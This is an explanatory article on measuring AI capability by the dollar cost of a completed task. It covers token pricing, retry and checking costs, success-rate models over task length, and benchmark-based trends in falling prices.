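# Dollar cost per completed task as a measure of AI capability

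## What it means to price a completed task

The dollar cost per completed task measures AI capability by how much it costs an AI system to finish a piece of work to a required standard. It supplements the usual measure, the benchmark score, which is the share of a fixed set of test tasks that a system gets right. Benchmark scores often leave out the cost of those right answers. *MirrorCode*, a test from the research group Epoch AI, requires an AI system to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines on this test for $251. Epoch AI believes the same job would take a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks.

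Unlike a percentage score, a dollar figure can be compared directly with an engineer's pay. But the cost per completed task depends on what counts as complete. The rebuilt toolkit passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, and Epoch AI describes it as near-perfect rather than strictly solved. Most buyers would probably accept it, but a strict grader would record a failure, and the $251 would have been spent without completing the task.

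### Tokens and the bill

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Developers who build on a model generally pay by the token. OpenAI's help pages describe the usual scheme, which has one rate for input tokens (the text the model reads), a lower rate for cached input tokens (text the provider has already processed and stored) and a higher rate for output tokens (the text the model writes, including any reasoning before the answer). The bill is the sum of the three charges. These are list prices, which may differ from what the tokens cost to produce, and they vary enormously between models. OpenAI charges a hundred times as much for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices slightly lower than Astra's for input and output, and much lower for cached input.

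| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

Charges at the cached rate can make up most of the cost of running an agent. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. The model keeps no memory from one step to the next, so at each step it has to reread the record of the job so far.

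Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, and each step adds to the record 500 tokens written by the model and 1,500 returned by its tools. After 100 steps the record is about 210,000 tokens long, but the model has read 10.9 million tokens because it rereads the existing record at every step. Doubling the number of steps would nearly quadruple the tokens read. At Claude Fable 5.2's full input rate, the 100-step run costs about $89. If the provider bills all the repeated text at the cached rate, it costs about $5.80, excluding any charge for storing the text.

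The same token counts would cost about $15 on GPT-6 Astra, more than two and a half times as much, although Astra's input and output rates are only a quarter higher. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it cut the price of rereading by 75% and left the base price unchanged, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Long prompts can also raise the rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists double input and cache rates for any prompt over 272,000 tokens, a length the agent in the example would exceed at its 133rd step.

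Per-token rates also don't show how many tokens a model will use. Google sells two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, at the same price per token. The programmer Simon Willison asked why both exist, and found the answer in Google's statement that Argon uses fewer tokens per turn. Argon should therefore finish a given job for less.

### Harness, attempts and success rate

The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and decides when it stops. Many of its settings directly affect the cost of a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which the harness replaced the older part of its record of the task with a summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. The summaries were meant to let the model continue beyond the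 amount of text it can read at once, but they also keep the cost of each step from continually rising.

It is hard to know how much a better harness saves in practice, because most published cases come from vendors. One of the larger reported savings is in OpenAI's *Asana cuts model costs 76x in browser tests with GPT-6.1 Sol*, a customer story from October 2026. Asana, which makes project-management software, reworked its browser agent and cut the estimated model cost in tests to $0.47 a run, which implies about $36 before. The story is marketing, but even if the true saving were a tenth as large, it would exceed the gap between many competing models' list prices.

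An attempt is one run of the agent at a task, ending when the agent stops or reaches a limit on tokens or time. Models behave differently from run to run, so evaluators make several attempts at each task and report a success rate, the share of attempts that meet the standard. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, makes six attempts per task. Failed attempts also cost money, so if an attempt costs $2 and succeeds half the time, a completed task costs about $4.

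That arithmetic assumes that retrying helps, and often it doesn't. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for an agent running GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retries are worth paying for only on the tasks with mixed results, and there is no sensible price for a task the agent always fails.

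### Why a score needs a budget

The case against reporting scores without costs goes back at least to *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024). At the time, researchers were publishing elaborate agents that planned, debugged and reflected on their own code, and claiming that each had the best score on some benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues reran three of these agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, alongside some very simple alternatives. One alternative called the model again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the example tests, with a little more randomness each time.

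The simple retry strategy did about as well as the best of the elaborate agents. Two of the three elaborate agents cost over 50% more, and the third cost over 50 times more. None of their papers had reported cost as a headline result, so the field had been crediting clever design for gains that simple retries could have produced. There is also no obvious point at which more retries stop helping. Kapoor and colleagues cite an earlier programming system, AlphaCode, whose accuracy rose from near zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

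They proposed plotting accuracy against cost to show which agents no other agent beats on both measures. Some later work has adopted this idea. For example, *DeltaSelect* (2026), a method for testing changes to coding agents, cites them and records the model cost next to the score for every evaluation.

Kapoor and colleagues themselves raise a reasonable objection to measuring cost in dollars. Prices change, and a big provider may charge less because of its size rather than because its model is better. A scientist testing whether a new design works may therefore prefer a steadier unit, such as the computing power used in training. A buyer, however, needs to know the dollar cost itself, and substitutes are misleading. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing token counts along with dollars, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices. Costs calculated at launch prices can go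 out of date, as with Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon, which Google launched with a doubling of the price already scheduled for December 1, 2026.

A benchmark can measure cost accurately and still misrepresent what a task costs in real use. NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, gives the model all the questions about a book at once, so the model processes the book only once. Real readers ask one question at a time, and without caching, the model must process the whole novel again for each question. Kapoor and colleagues compared this whole-novel approach with a system that looks up only the relevant passages. In realistic use, the lookup system was more than 20 times cheaper at about the same accuracy, but on the benchmark it was only twice as cheap.

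More recent experiments have measured how much scores change with the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from 2025 and 2026 far more tokens than published evaluations usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt added 11.7 percentage points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, which collects expert-level questions from many subjects, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9. But on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, more than 600 times the usual budget added 0.3 points, and nearly doubling an already large budget on the software test SWE-Bench Pro added no more than that.

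The two large averages deserve some caution. The spread across models is nearly as large as the averages themselves, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous, since an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right. In half of the attempts, the model was told whether each submission was correct, feedback that a paying customer can rarely provide. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it.

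AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a much bigger effect on software tasks, about 25% from raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The results probably differ because of the starting point. Published evaluations of these software tests already allow up to 7 or 16 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues counted only the gains beyond that. Either way, an evaluation should report a score curve, which plots performance against money or tokens spent. A single score is one point on that curve. Epoch AI notes that many software benchmarks stop at around $1 to $10 of inference spend (the money paid to run a trained model on a task), even for work that would take a person weeks.

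Comparing systems only by their scores can hide large differences in cost. In September 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in a passage that Willison quotes, found that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5 on its index of coding agents at less than half the cost per task.

The same problem affects the time horizon, a measure that METR introduced in 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. On the tasks it completes, the model is typically several times faster than the person.

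Longer tasks need more tokens, so a cap on tokens cuts off the longest tasks first and shortens the measured horizon. For the best models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Both estimates use an 80% success rate rather than 50%.

### Three questions about cost

People who say AI is getting cheaper and people who say it is getting more expensive are often both right, because they are answering different questions.

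The fixed-score cost is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given level of performance. Tracking it shows how the cost of a fixed task changes over time. It falls when token prices fall, and also when a small model catches up with last year's large one. But it is undefined until some model reaches the chosen level, so a record of falling prices for old tasks leaves out much of the improvement McFadyen and colleagues found. Newer models improved mainly by solving tasks that older ones could not, and by solving them more consistently. Token savings were less uniform, with no clear trend on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

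The frontier cost, which is the price of the best performance available at a given date, can rise while the fixed-score cost falls. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whom METR quotes in a review of capability metrics, find this combination. AISI's data suggest one way it can happen. The number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time the task takes a human, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a 40-hour task should need about 13 to 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. If the best agents progress from one-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks while the price of a token drops tenfold, the one-hour task will cost a tenth of what it did, but the most ambitious run anyone can usefully buy will cost about 1.3 to 4 times as much as before.

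Neither figure involves a person. Finding how large a task an AI can do for less than a person would charge also requires the person's score curve. METR's review describes a common pattern in which agents make quick progress on a small budget and then level off, while people start slowly and keep improving. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two curves cross, meaning that an agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. Above that budget, the person is the better value. Cheaper tokens raise the horizon, and so would higher wages, even if the AI didn't change. If agents do better at every budget, the curves never cross and the horizon is undefined.

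### Cost is not value

None of these quantities is the market value of the work. In OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, writes that the question for a business is whether the value of completed work grows faster than the cost of producing it. Friar counts employee time, human review and rework in that cost, along with tokens. She also argues that a model with more expensive tokens can be cheaper per successful task because it needs fewer tries and less checking. This is convenient for a company that sells expensive models, but the arithmetic is correct, and one can measure whether the argument holds for a particular job.

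A task's cost can differ widely from its value. Rebuilding the bioinformatics toolkit took $251 of inference and might have taken an engineer months, but a near-perfect copy would sell for very little because the original is free and open source. A one-line repair to a bank's payment system could cost cents in tokens and save a large amount of money.

Reliability further complicates pricing. METR's review points out that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, although both add five points to a benchmark score. If an agent fails one time in twenty, somebody still has to check all twenty results.

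## How cost per completed task is calculated

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula for the cost of a completed task when some attempts fail. The formula divides the expected cost of one attempt, C, by the probability that an attempt succeeds, R, and the result, C/R, is called the cost-of-pass.

The rule follows if attempts are independent and the buyer retries until one succeeds. Let N be the average number of attempts this takes. The buyer pays for one attempt, which fails with probability 1 − R, and after a failure the buyer can expect to need N more. So N = 1 + (1 − R)N, which gives N = 1/R, and N attempts at C dollars each cost C/R. Erol and colleagues estimate R by running a model many times on the same problem with the same settings. They estimate C by multiplying the average token counts by current prices and adding any charges for tools.

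A task with a very low success rate can still have a low cost per success. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* reports results from the company's tests of AI hacking ability. On one challenge, which involved a misused cryptographic scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 a run. Dividing the cost per run by the success rate gives about $224 per success, which many attackers could afford. The successful runs cost only $2.87 on average, because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while failed runs can continue to the limit. Counting only the successful runs would therefore understate the cost per success by a factor of almost 80.

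Cost per completed task can be very noisy when few runs succeed. On a harder challenge, the model's runs cost $40.18 each and 4.16% of them succeeded, which works out to $965 per success. That rate matches one success in 24 runs, in which case a second success would have halved the cost per success.

Cost-of-pass is infinite for a problem the model never solves. Erol and colleagues therefore let the buyer hire a human expert instead, and count each problem at the cheapest model's cost-of-pass or the expert's fee, whichever is lower. They call this the frontier cost-of-pass, though it is closer to a fixed-score cost than to a frontier cost. If a model solves one problem for $16 and can't solve another that an expert solves for $240, the average is $128. This assumes the buyer knows in advance which problem to send to the expert; otherwise, the buyer also pays for the model's failed attempts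 at the second problem.

No number of failures proves that a success rate is zero. If a model fails n times in a row, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 3/n, and therefore that the expected cost of a success is at least about a third of the money already spent. Irregular therefore asks evaluators to report how much they spent on unsolved tasks. A task still unsolved after $10,000 is probably expensive to solve, whereas one that evaluators abandoned after $2 might be cheap.

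### Why later retries cost more

The derivation of C/R assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. That may be roughly right for a single task, but benchmarks and real workloads mix easy tasks with hard ones. Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, works through a case in which half the tasks have a 90% chance of success per attempt and half have a 10% chance. The first attempt completes half of all tasks, so each completion takes an average of two attempts. Nine-tenths of the remaining tasks are hard. Allowing a second attempt at these raises completions to 59% of all tasks and the average number of attempts to 1.5 per task, so each completion now takes about 2.5 attempts. If every task had a 50% chance, the second attempt would have raised completions to 75%, and each completion would still have taken two attempts.

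The gap widens for a buyer who needs every task completed. Easy tasks take 1.1 attempts on average and hard ones take 10, so the average across both is 5.6 attempts, nearly three times the number you get by dividing by the overall success rate.

Huang measured the effect using recorded runs of one coding agent, which used GPT-5 to attempt 500 software repair tasks four times each. Huang replayed each task's runs in every possible order, stopping at the first success or at a set number of attempts.

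| Attempts allowed | Tasks completed | Average cost per completion | Cost of each completion added by the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $1.13 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $1.32 | $10.14 |

Whether to try again should depend on the figure in the last column. A fourth attempt is worth buying only if a completed repair is worth more than $10.14, although the average completion costs $1.32. Most engineers would charge more than $10 to fix almost any bug, so all four attempts look like good value here. Allowing four attempts instead of one raised the average cost per completion by 90% for this agent, by about 77% across 12 other coding setups and by 24% on a test of customer-service agents.

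Each of Huang's retries starts from scratch, using nothing from the previous failure. In practice, a user might see what went wrong and rewrite the instructions, which could give the second attempt a better chance. A failed attempt can also make the task harder. Irregular points out that an attacker who tries many poorly defended targets loses little by failing, but a failure against a well-defended target may alert its owner and cause the attacker to lose access. C/R applies only if a failed attempt leaves the task unchanged.

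### Adding the cost of checking

The buyer also has to check whether each attempt succeeded to know when to stop trying. In Huang's data, automated tests check whether a repair worked, but a person usually has to check a legal brief or a slide deck. If checking one attempt costs r, and the check is always right, a completed task costs (C + r)/R.

Suppose an AI attempt uses $4 of tokens and succeeds 25% of the time. Each success then costs an average of $4 / 0.25 = $16. If checking each attempt costs another $50, a success costs $54 / 0.25 = $216. A person who takes two hours at $120 an hour would charge $240, so including checking raises the cost ratio (the AI's cost divided by the human cost) from 0.07 to 0.9. Checking accounts for $200 of the $216, so halving the token price would save only $8 per success, whereas raising the success rate from 25% to 30% would save $36. If the success rate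 fell below 22.5%, the person would be cheaper.

Models with cheap attempts can be expensive to use because each failure also has to be checked. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (Chan and Allen, 2026) applied a version of this formula to image editing, with up to four attempts per edit. It assumed 20 seconds of inspection per image at $50 an hour, or about 28 cents, which is more than the price of an image from any of the models. Seedream 4.0 cost 3 cents per image but $1.42 per successful edit, while Riverflow 2 cost 15 cents per image and $0.66 per successful edit. Chan and Allen work for Sourceful, which makes Riverflow, so the ranking needs some caution, but anyone can recalculate the costs with a different inspection time.

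Few buyers would retry forever. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional work, price a more realistic procedure in which an expert checks the model's output once and does the whole job by hand if it isn't good enough. With H as the human cost, this comes to C + r + (1 − R)H. In the example above that is $4 + $50 + 0.75 × $240 = $234, which barely improves on the $240 for skipping the model altogether. They also give a formula for n attempts before the person takes over:

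(C + r) × [1 − (1 − R)^n] / R + (1 − R)^n × H

As n grows, this approaches the earlier formula, (C + r)/R. If the success rate stays the same on every attempt, then for any n, each further attempt lowers the expected bill when (C + r)/R is less than H. When it is more than H, the buyer should not make even the first attempt. Huang's results are a reason to doubt that the success rate stays constant, and therefore to stop earlier than the formula suggests.

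Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas leave out the cost of reviewing human work, the chance that the human's work is also bad, and the possibility of very expensive mistakes. Some of the simplifications raise the AI's estimated cost. The formulas assume a complete redo whenever an output loses to the expert's version, although graders most often described GPT-5's losing outputs as acceptable but weaker. A professional would probably also write better prompts and check outputs faster after getting used to the task.

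All of these formulas assume that the checker catches every failure. Careless checking lowers the measured cost, because some wrong outputs are counted as completed tasks. Suppose the $50 check catches only 90% of failures. The buyer then accepts 32.5% of attempts, made up of the 25% that are right and another 7.5% that are wrong. Each accepted output costs $54 / 0.325 = $166, down from $216, but 23% of accepted outputs are faulty. If each faulty output costs $500 to fix later, the real cost per accepted output is about $281, which is more than the person would have charged.

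*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long a worker should spend checking AI drafts, given that longer checks find more faults but with diminishing returns. In Lijo's example, a fault takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix, and ten hours to sort out if it is missed. Checking is then worthwhile when more than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. Above that threshold, a worker who knows the error rate and checks for the optimal time will miss faults in about 0.85% of drafts, whatever the error rate. A better model therefore makes the work faster, but the finished work has no fewer faults until the model is good enough to use unchecked. Showing with 95% confidence that a model has reached that point would take 352 checked drafts in a row without a fault.

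The conclusion depends on the assumed shape of the search, and Lijo finds that it holds only approximately under other assumptions. The prediction that misplaced trust makes work faster and worse is more robust. Lijo tested it with an AI model checking briefs that another AI had drafted from company filings. When the instructions gave the drafter's error rate as a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. It is not known whether people would behave the same way.

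Review cost also limits the savings from better models. If checking a job costs $50 and a person would do the job for $240, the cost ratio can't go below about 0.21, even with a free and perfect model.

### The half-life model

So far R has been a fixed number, but agents succeed less often on longer tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) used METR's time-horizon data to propose a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake for each minute a person would need for the task. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% time horizon, h, is its half-life. An agent succeeds on half of the tasks of length h, a quarter of those of length 2h and an eighth of those of length 3h.

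One reason to expect this pattern is that long tasks may consist of many small steps, and the agent has to get all of them right. In Ord's example, an agent that has a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model also implies that agents are highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. An agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as h, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long.

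This model of success rates gives a cost formula if the cost of an attempt is assumed to be proportional to the task's length, t. The AI's success rate is 2^(−t/h), where h is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so its expected cost per completed task is proportional to t × 2^(t/h). A person's cost is proportional to t. The ratio of AI cost to human cost is therefore the ratio for a single attempt multiplied by 2^(t/h), and it doubles each time the task's length increases by h.

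Suppose that one attempt costs 3% of what a person would charge, a ratio that has to come from time-horizon data.

| Task length, in horizon-lengths | Success rate | Cost ratio per completed task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.12 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.96 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 1.92 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 31 |

Break-even comes at a task length of about five horizons, or about ten hours for an agent with a two-hour horizon. Halving the price of tokens extends this by only one horizon, to about 12 hours, because it offsets only one doubling in cost. Doubling the horizon at the same cost per attempt extends it to about 20 hours. On this model, a long horizon matters much more than cheap tokens for long tasks.

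Break-even comes at much shorter tasks when a person has to check the work. If reviewing each attempt takes a fifth of the task's length, the ratio for one attempt rises from 3% to 23%, and break-even falls to about 2.1 horizon-lengths.

Treating the cost of an attempt as proportional to task length is an approximation. If tokens grow with task length to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, as AISI estimates, long attempts would cost somewhat less than this, though rereading a growing record of the work would add to their cost. Neither effect changes the result much, because the exponential term soon outweighs both.

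### Checked intermediate steps

Cost grows exponentially because any mistake means starting the task again. If someone can divide a long task into pieces and check each piece before the next one begins, only the failed piece has to be redone. In the table above, a task ten horizon-lengths long costs 31 times the human price when done in a single run. If the same task is split into ten pieces of one horizon-length each, every piece takes two attempts on average, so the whole task costs twice as much as one run without mistakes, or 6% of the human price. The ratio stays at 6% for a task of a hundred pieces.

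Splitting the task into pieces helps only because each piece is checked. Under the half-life model, ten unchecked pieces in a row have the same chance of success as one long run, about one in a thousand.

Checks also cost money, so the pieces shouldn't be too small. If each check costs 5% of what a person would charge for one horizon-length of work, the cost ratio is 0.16 for pieces of that length. It rises to 0.18 for pieces half as long, because they need twice as many checks, and to 0.22 for pieces twice as long, because they fail more often.

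This works only if the task divides cleanly into pieces and faults show up at the end of the piece in which they occur. Software with good tests often meets both conditions, but a research project often doesn't, because a bad choice of question in the first week may not become apparent until the third month.

### Whether failure rates fall during a task

Ord offered the constant failure rate as a rough default, and noted that people in METR's data did better on long tasks than it predicts. In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the same data, the Weibull distribution, which engineers and medical statisticians use when the risk of failure changes over time. With its added shape parameter, k, the success rate is 2^(−(t/h)^k). When k is 1, this is Ord's model. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls the longer an agent has worked without failing.

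Hamilton found k below 1 for every model tested, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. These results changed Ord's mind, and in February Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate. They do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than h, and worse on shorter ones.

The change greatly affects cost. If an attempt costs 3% of the human price, the AI breaks even at the task length where its success rate has fallen to 3%, far from the 50% point that METR measures best. The next table compares the half-life model, a Weibull curve with k of 0.6, and the S-shaped logistic curve that METR fits. The logistic curve's slope makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon, roughly what METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

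| Assumed curve | Success rate at 10 horizon-lengths | Break-even, in horizon-lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life (constant failure rate) | 0.1% | 5 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Logistic | 9.1% | 32 |

With k at 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range for leading models, the Weibull break-even is only about six. We can't tell from the data which row is right, because Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven. The two curves are nearly the same at middling success rates and differ at the extremes, where there are few results. The disagreement is just as large for very reliable work. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve.

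These curves don't reliably show how the failure rate changes during a task. Suppose each task has a constant failure rate, but the rate is higher for some tasks than for others. Among long tasks, the hard ones almost always fail, so most successes come from easy ones. The combined curve then flattens out as if the failure rate were falling. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mix of constant failure rates can produce any Weibull curve with k of 1 or less, and any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less. Even failure rates that rise during each task could produce these curves.

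The two explanations have different consequences for a buyer. If each agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task, it is reasonable to retry a long task that failed once. If the curve instead reflects a mix of easy and hard tasks, the failures are mostly hard ones and Huang's problem applies again. Dividing by the average success rate would then understate the cost of finishing every task, and a break-even of 15 horizon-lengths would be too optimistic.

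Running the same task repeatedly can help separate the explanations, because mixed difficulty makes runs of the same task succeed or fail together. Zhao reports that an independent analysis of this kind on METR's data found corrected values of k above 1, which would mean failure rates rise. But such analyses have to assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

Zhao tested a version of that assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the task had 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step task, it got them right in only 573. A second model showed a larger drop between 48 and 96 steps. Much of the effect seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and results from small models doing arithmetic may not apply to leading agents writing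 software. If the result does hold for those agents, it is another reason to give them short pieces of work with a check after each one.

### Measures built on two score curves

A pass-or-fail success rate suits tasks with a definite end, but many tasks, such as making a program run faster, can always be improved a little more by spending more money. For these, METR starts from two curves, s_A(x) for the agent and s_H(x) for people, which give the score each reaches after spending x dollars.

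An invented example shows how the measures differ. Suppose people gain one point for every $40, and the agent's score is the square root of the dollars spent. The agent gets 10 points for $100 and 20 for $400, while people get 2.5 and 10. Both reach 40 points at $1,600, and people score higher beyond that.

| Measure | Definition | In the example | If agents win at every budget |
|---|---|---|---|
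| Score at fixed spend | s_A(x) for a chosen x | 10 points for $100 | Still works, unless agents reach the maximum score |
| Spend at fixed score | The least x at which s_A(x) reaches the target | $900 for 30 points | Still works |
| Human-relative cost | Human spend divided by agent spend for the same score | $1,200 / $900 = 1.33 at 30 points | Still works for scores that people can reach |
| Cost saving | The largest gap, in dollars, between human and agent spend for the same score | $400, at 20 points | Usually has no maximum |
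| Expenditure horizon | The largest x at which s_A(x) is at least s_H(x) | $1,600 | Has no finite value |

Most benchmarks report an agent's score at a fixed spend, which is adequate if the score soon levels off as spending increases. The spend needed to reach a fixed score is the continuous version of cost per completed task.

Human-relative cost is the inverse of the cost ratio, so a value above 1 means the AI is cheaper. It depends heavily on the target score. In the example, it is 4 at 10 points, 1.33 at 30 and 0.8 at 50, so a claim that an agent is "four times cheaper than a person" is hard to interpret without the score. The value is the same at every target only if the AI's cost is a constant multiple of the human's at every score.

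METR (2026) introduced the expenditure horizon for optimization problems and illustrated it with a public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR's later review formally defines it as the upper limit, or supremum, of the budgets at which the agent matches or beats people, sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}. If the agent's and people's curves cross several times, the last crossing counts. Spending should include everything the work uses, such as tokens or wages and computing power for experiments.

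A buyer saves money by switching from the agent to people before the horizon, once another dollar spent on the agent buys less than a dollar spent on people. In the example, that happens after $400. A buyer who wants 40 points could spend $400 on the agent for the first 20 and $800 on people for the rest, for a total of $1,200. Using only the agent or only people would cost $1,600. The $400 difference is the cost saving. METR regards the cost saving as somewhat closer to the agent's economic value than the horizon is, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

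The saving relies on people being able to continue from the agent's result as productively as before. METR defends this assumption with a comparison to apple-picking, in which agents quickly pick the apples they can reach and leave the higher ones for people. The comparison would also explain why running an agent twice doesn't double the improvement, since the agent looks for the same apples both times. How well the comparison describes real research is less certain.

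Both measures are sensitive to errors in the human curve. If people actually need $50 per point in the example, 25% more than assumed, the expenditure horizon rises from $1,600 to $2,500 and the cost saving from $400 to $625, both increases of about 56%. METR argues that such errors should affect comparisons between models less than they affect the absolute figures. The horizon is also unstable when the two curves have similar slopes, because a small change in either curve can move the point where they cross a long way.

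Like the expenditure horizon, the cost saving usually fails if agents beat people at every budget. An agent that always costs a quarter as much as a person saves three-quarters of the human price on any job, so the saving keeps growing with the size of the job. Human-relative cost would still be 4 for this agent, but it can only be calculated for scores that people can reach at some price. For scores beyond human reach, METR suggests measuring agents as economists measure human researchers, by the dollars they need for each further 1% improvement.

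## What benchmark price records show

Benchmarks are useful for tracking changes in cost because their tasks stay the same while models and prices change. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculated how much it cost models to achieve their scores on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software projects).

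The scores and token counts come from Epoch AI's public benchmark data. The prices are those of each model's cheapest provider, taken from copies of Artificial Analysis's website that the Internet Archive saved between April 2024 and November 2025. A model whose price changed appears more than once. GPQA Diamond has the fullest record, with 138 prices for 93 models, while SWE-bench Verified has only 21 prices for 19 models.

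### The price of a fixed score

Gundlach and colleagues dropped every model that scored worse and cost more than an earlier one, since a buyer who cares about price would ignore it. They fitted this equation to the rest:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

The price is the cost of running the whole benchmark once, and t is the date in years. The logit of a score, ln(score / (1 − score)), spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. β₂ is the yearly change in log price among models with the same score.

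| Benchmark | Yearly price fall, best-value models | 90% confidence interval | Yearly price fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6-fold |

The paper summarizes this as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year in the cost of reaching a fixed score. The software result is weak because it has only 13 data points and its interval includes rising prices. The filter also creates some of the measured decline by removing later models that offer a worse deal than earlier ones. The filtered rate applies to a buyer who always switches to the best deal. Someone who picks a typical model of the day should expect a rate closer to the one in the last column.

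### Hardware, competition and algorithms

The price of reaching a given benchmark score can fall because chips improve, providers accept thinner margins, or models need less computing for the same result. To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies compete to host these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of the hardware. If open-weight prices fall more slowly than prices overall, the difference roughly measures the effect of competition. They assumed that hardware improvements cut the cost of a given amount of computing by 30% a year, a factor of about 1.4.

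| Benchmark | Total yearly fall | Hardware | Competition | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

The three factors multiply to give the total. "Algorithms" covers every technical improvement apart from hardware, including better training data and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) now estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Using that figure instead would lower the algorithmic factor only slightly, to about 3.1 on both benchmarks.

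The threefold figure is less certain than the close agreement between the two benchmarks makes it look. Among all open-weight models, without the filter, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than the hardware improvement alone. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were optimizing for other things, such as speed. The estimate of the competition factor also depends on the assumption that open and closed models improve technically at the same rate. If the closed labs have better methods, some of the effect attributed to competition on AIME is algorithmic progress.

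### Why estimates of the fall differ so much

An often-quoted earlier estimate is much higher. In 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that matched or beat various past performance levels on six benchmarks. They found that token prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. The median rose to 200 when they used only data from January 2024 onward.

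The 900-fold rate comes from four models over seven months. GPT-4o scored 53% on GPQA Diamond in May 2024 at $7.50 per million tokens, and in December the small model Phi-4 matched it at $0.12. That is a 62-fold drop, and extending the fitted trend line to a full year gives about 900-fold. Prices also tend to fall in jumps. The price of matching the original GPT-4 on the same benchmark fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.13 in May 2024, then only to $0.12 by that December.

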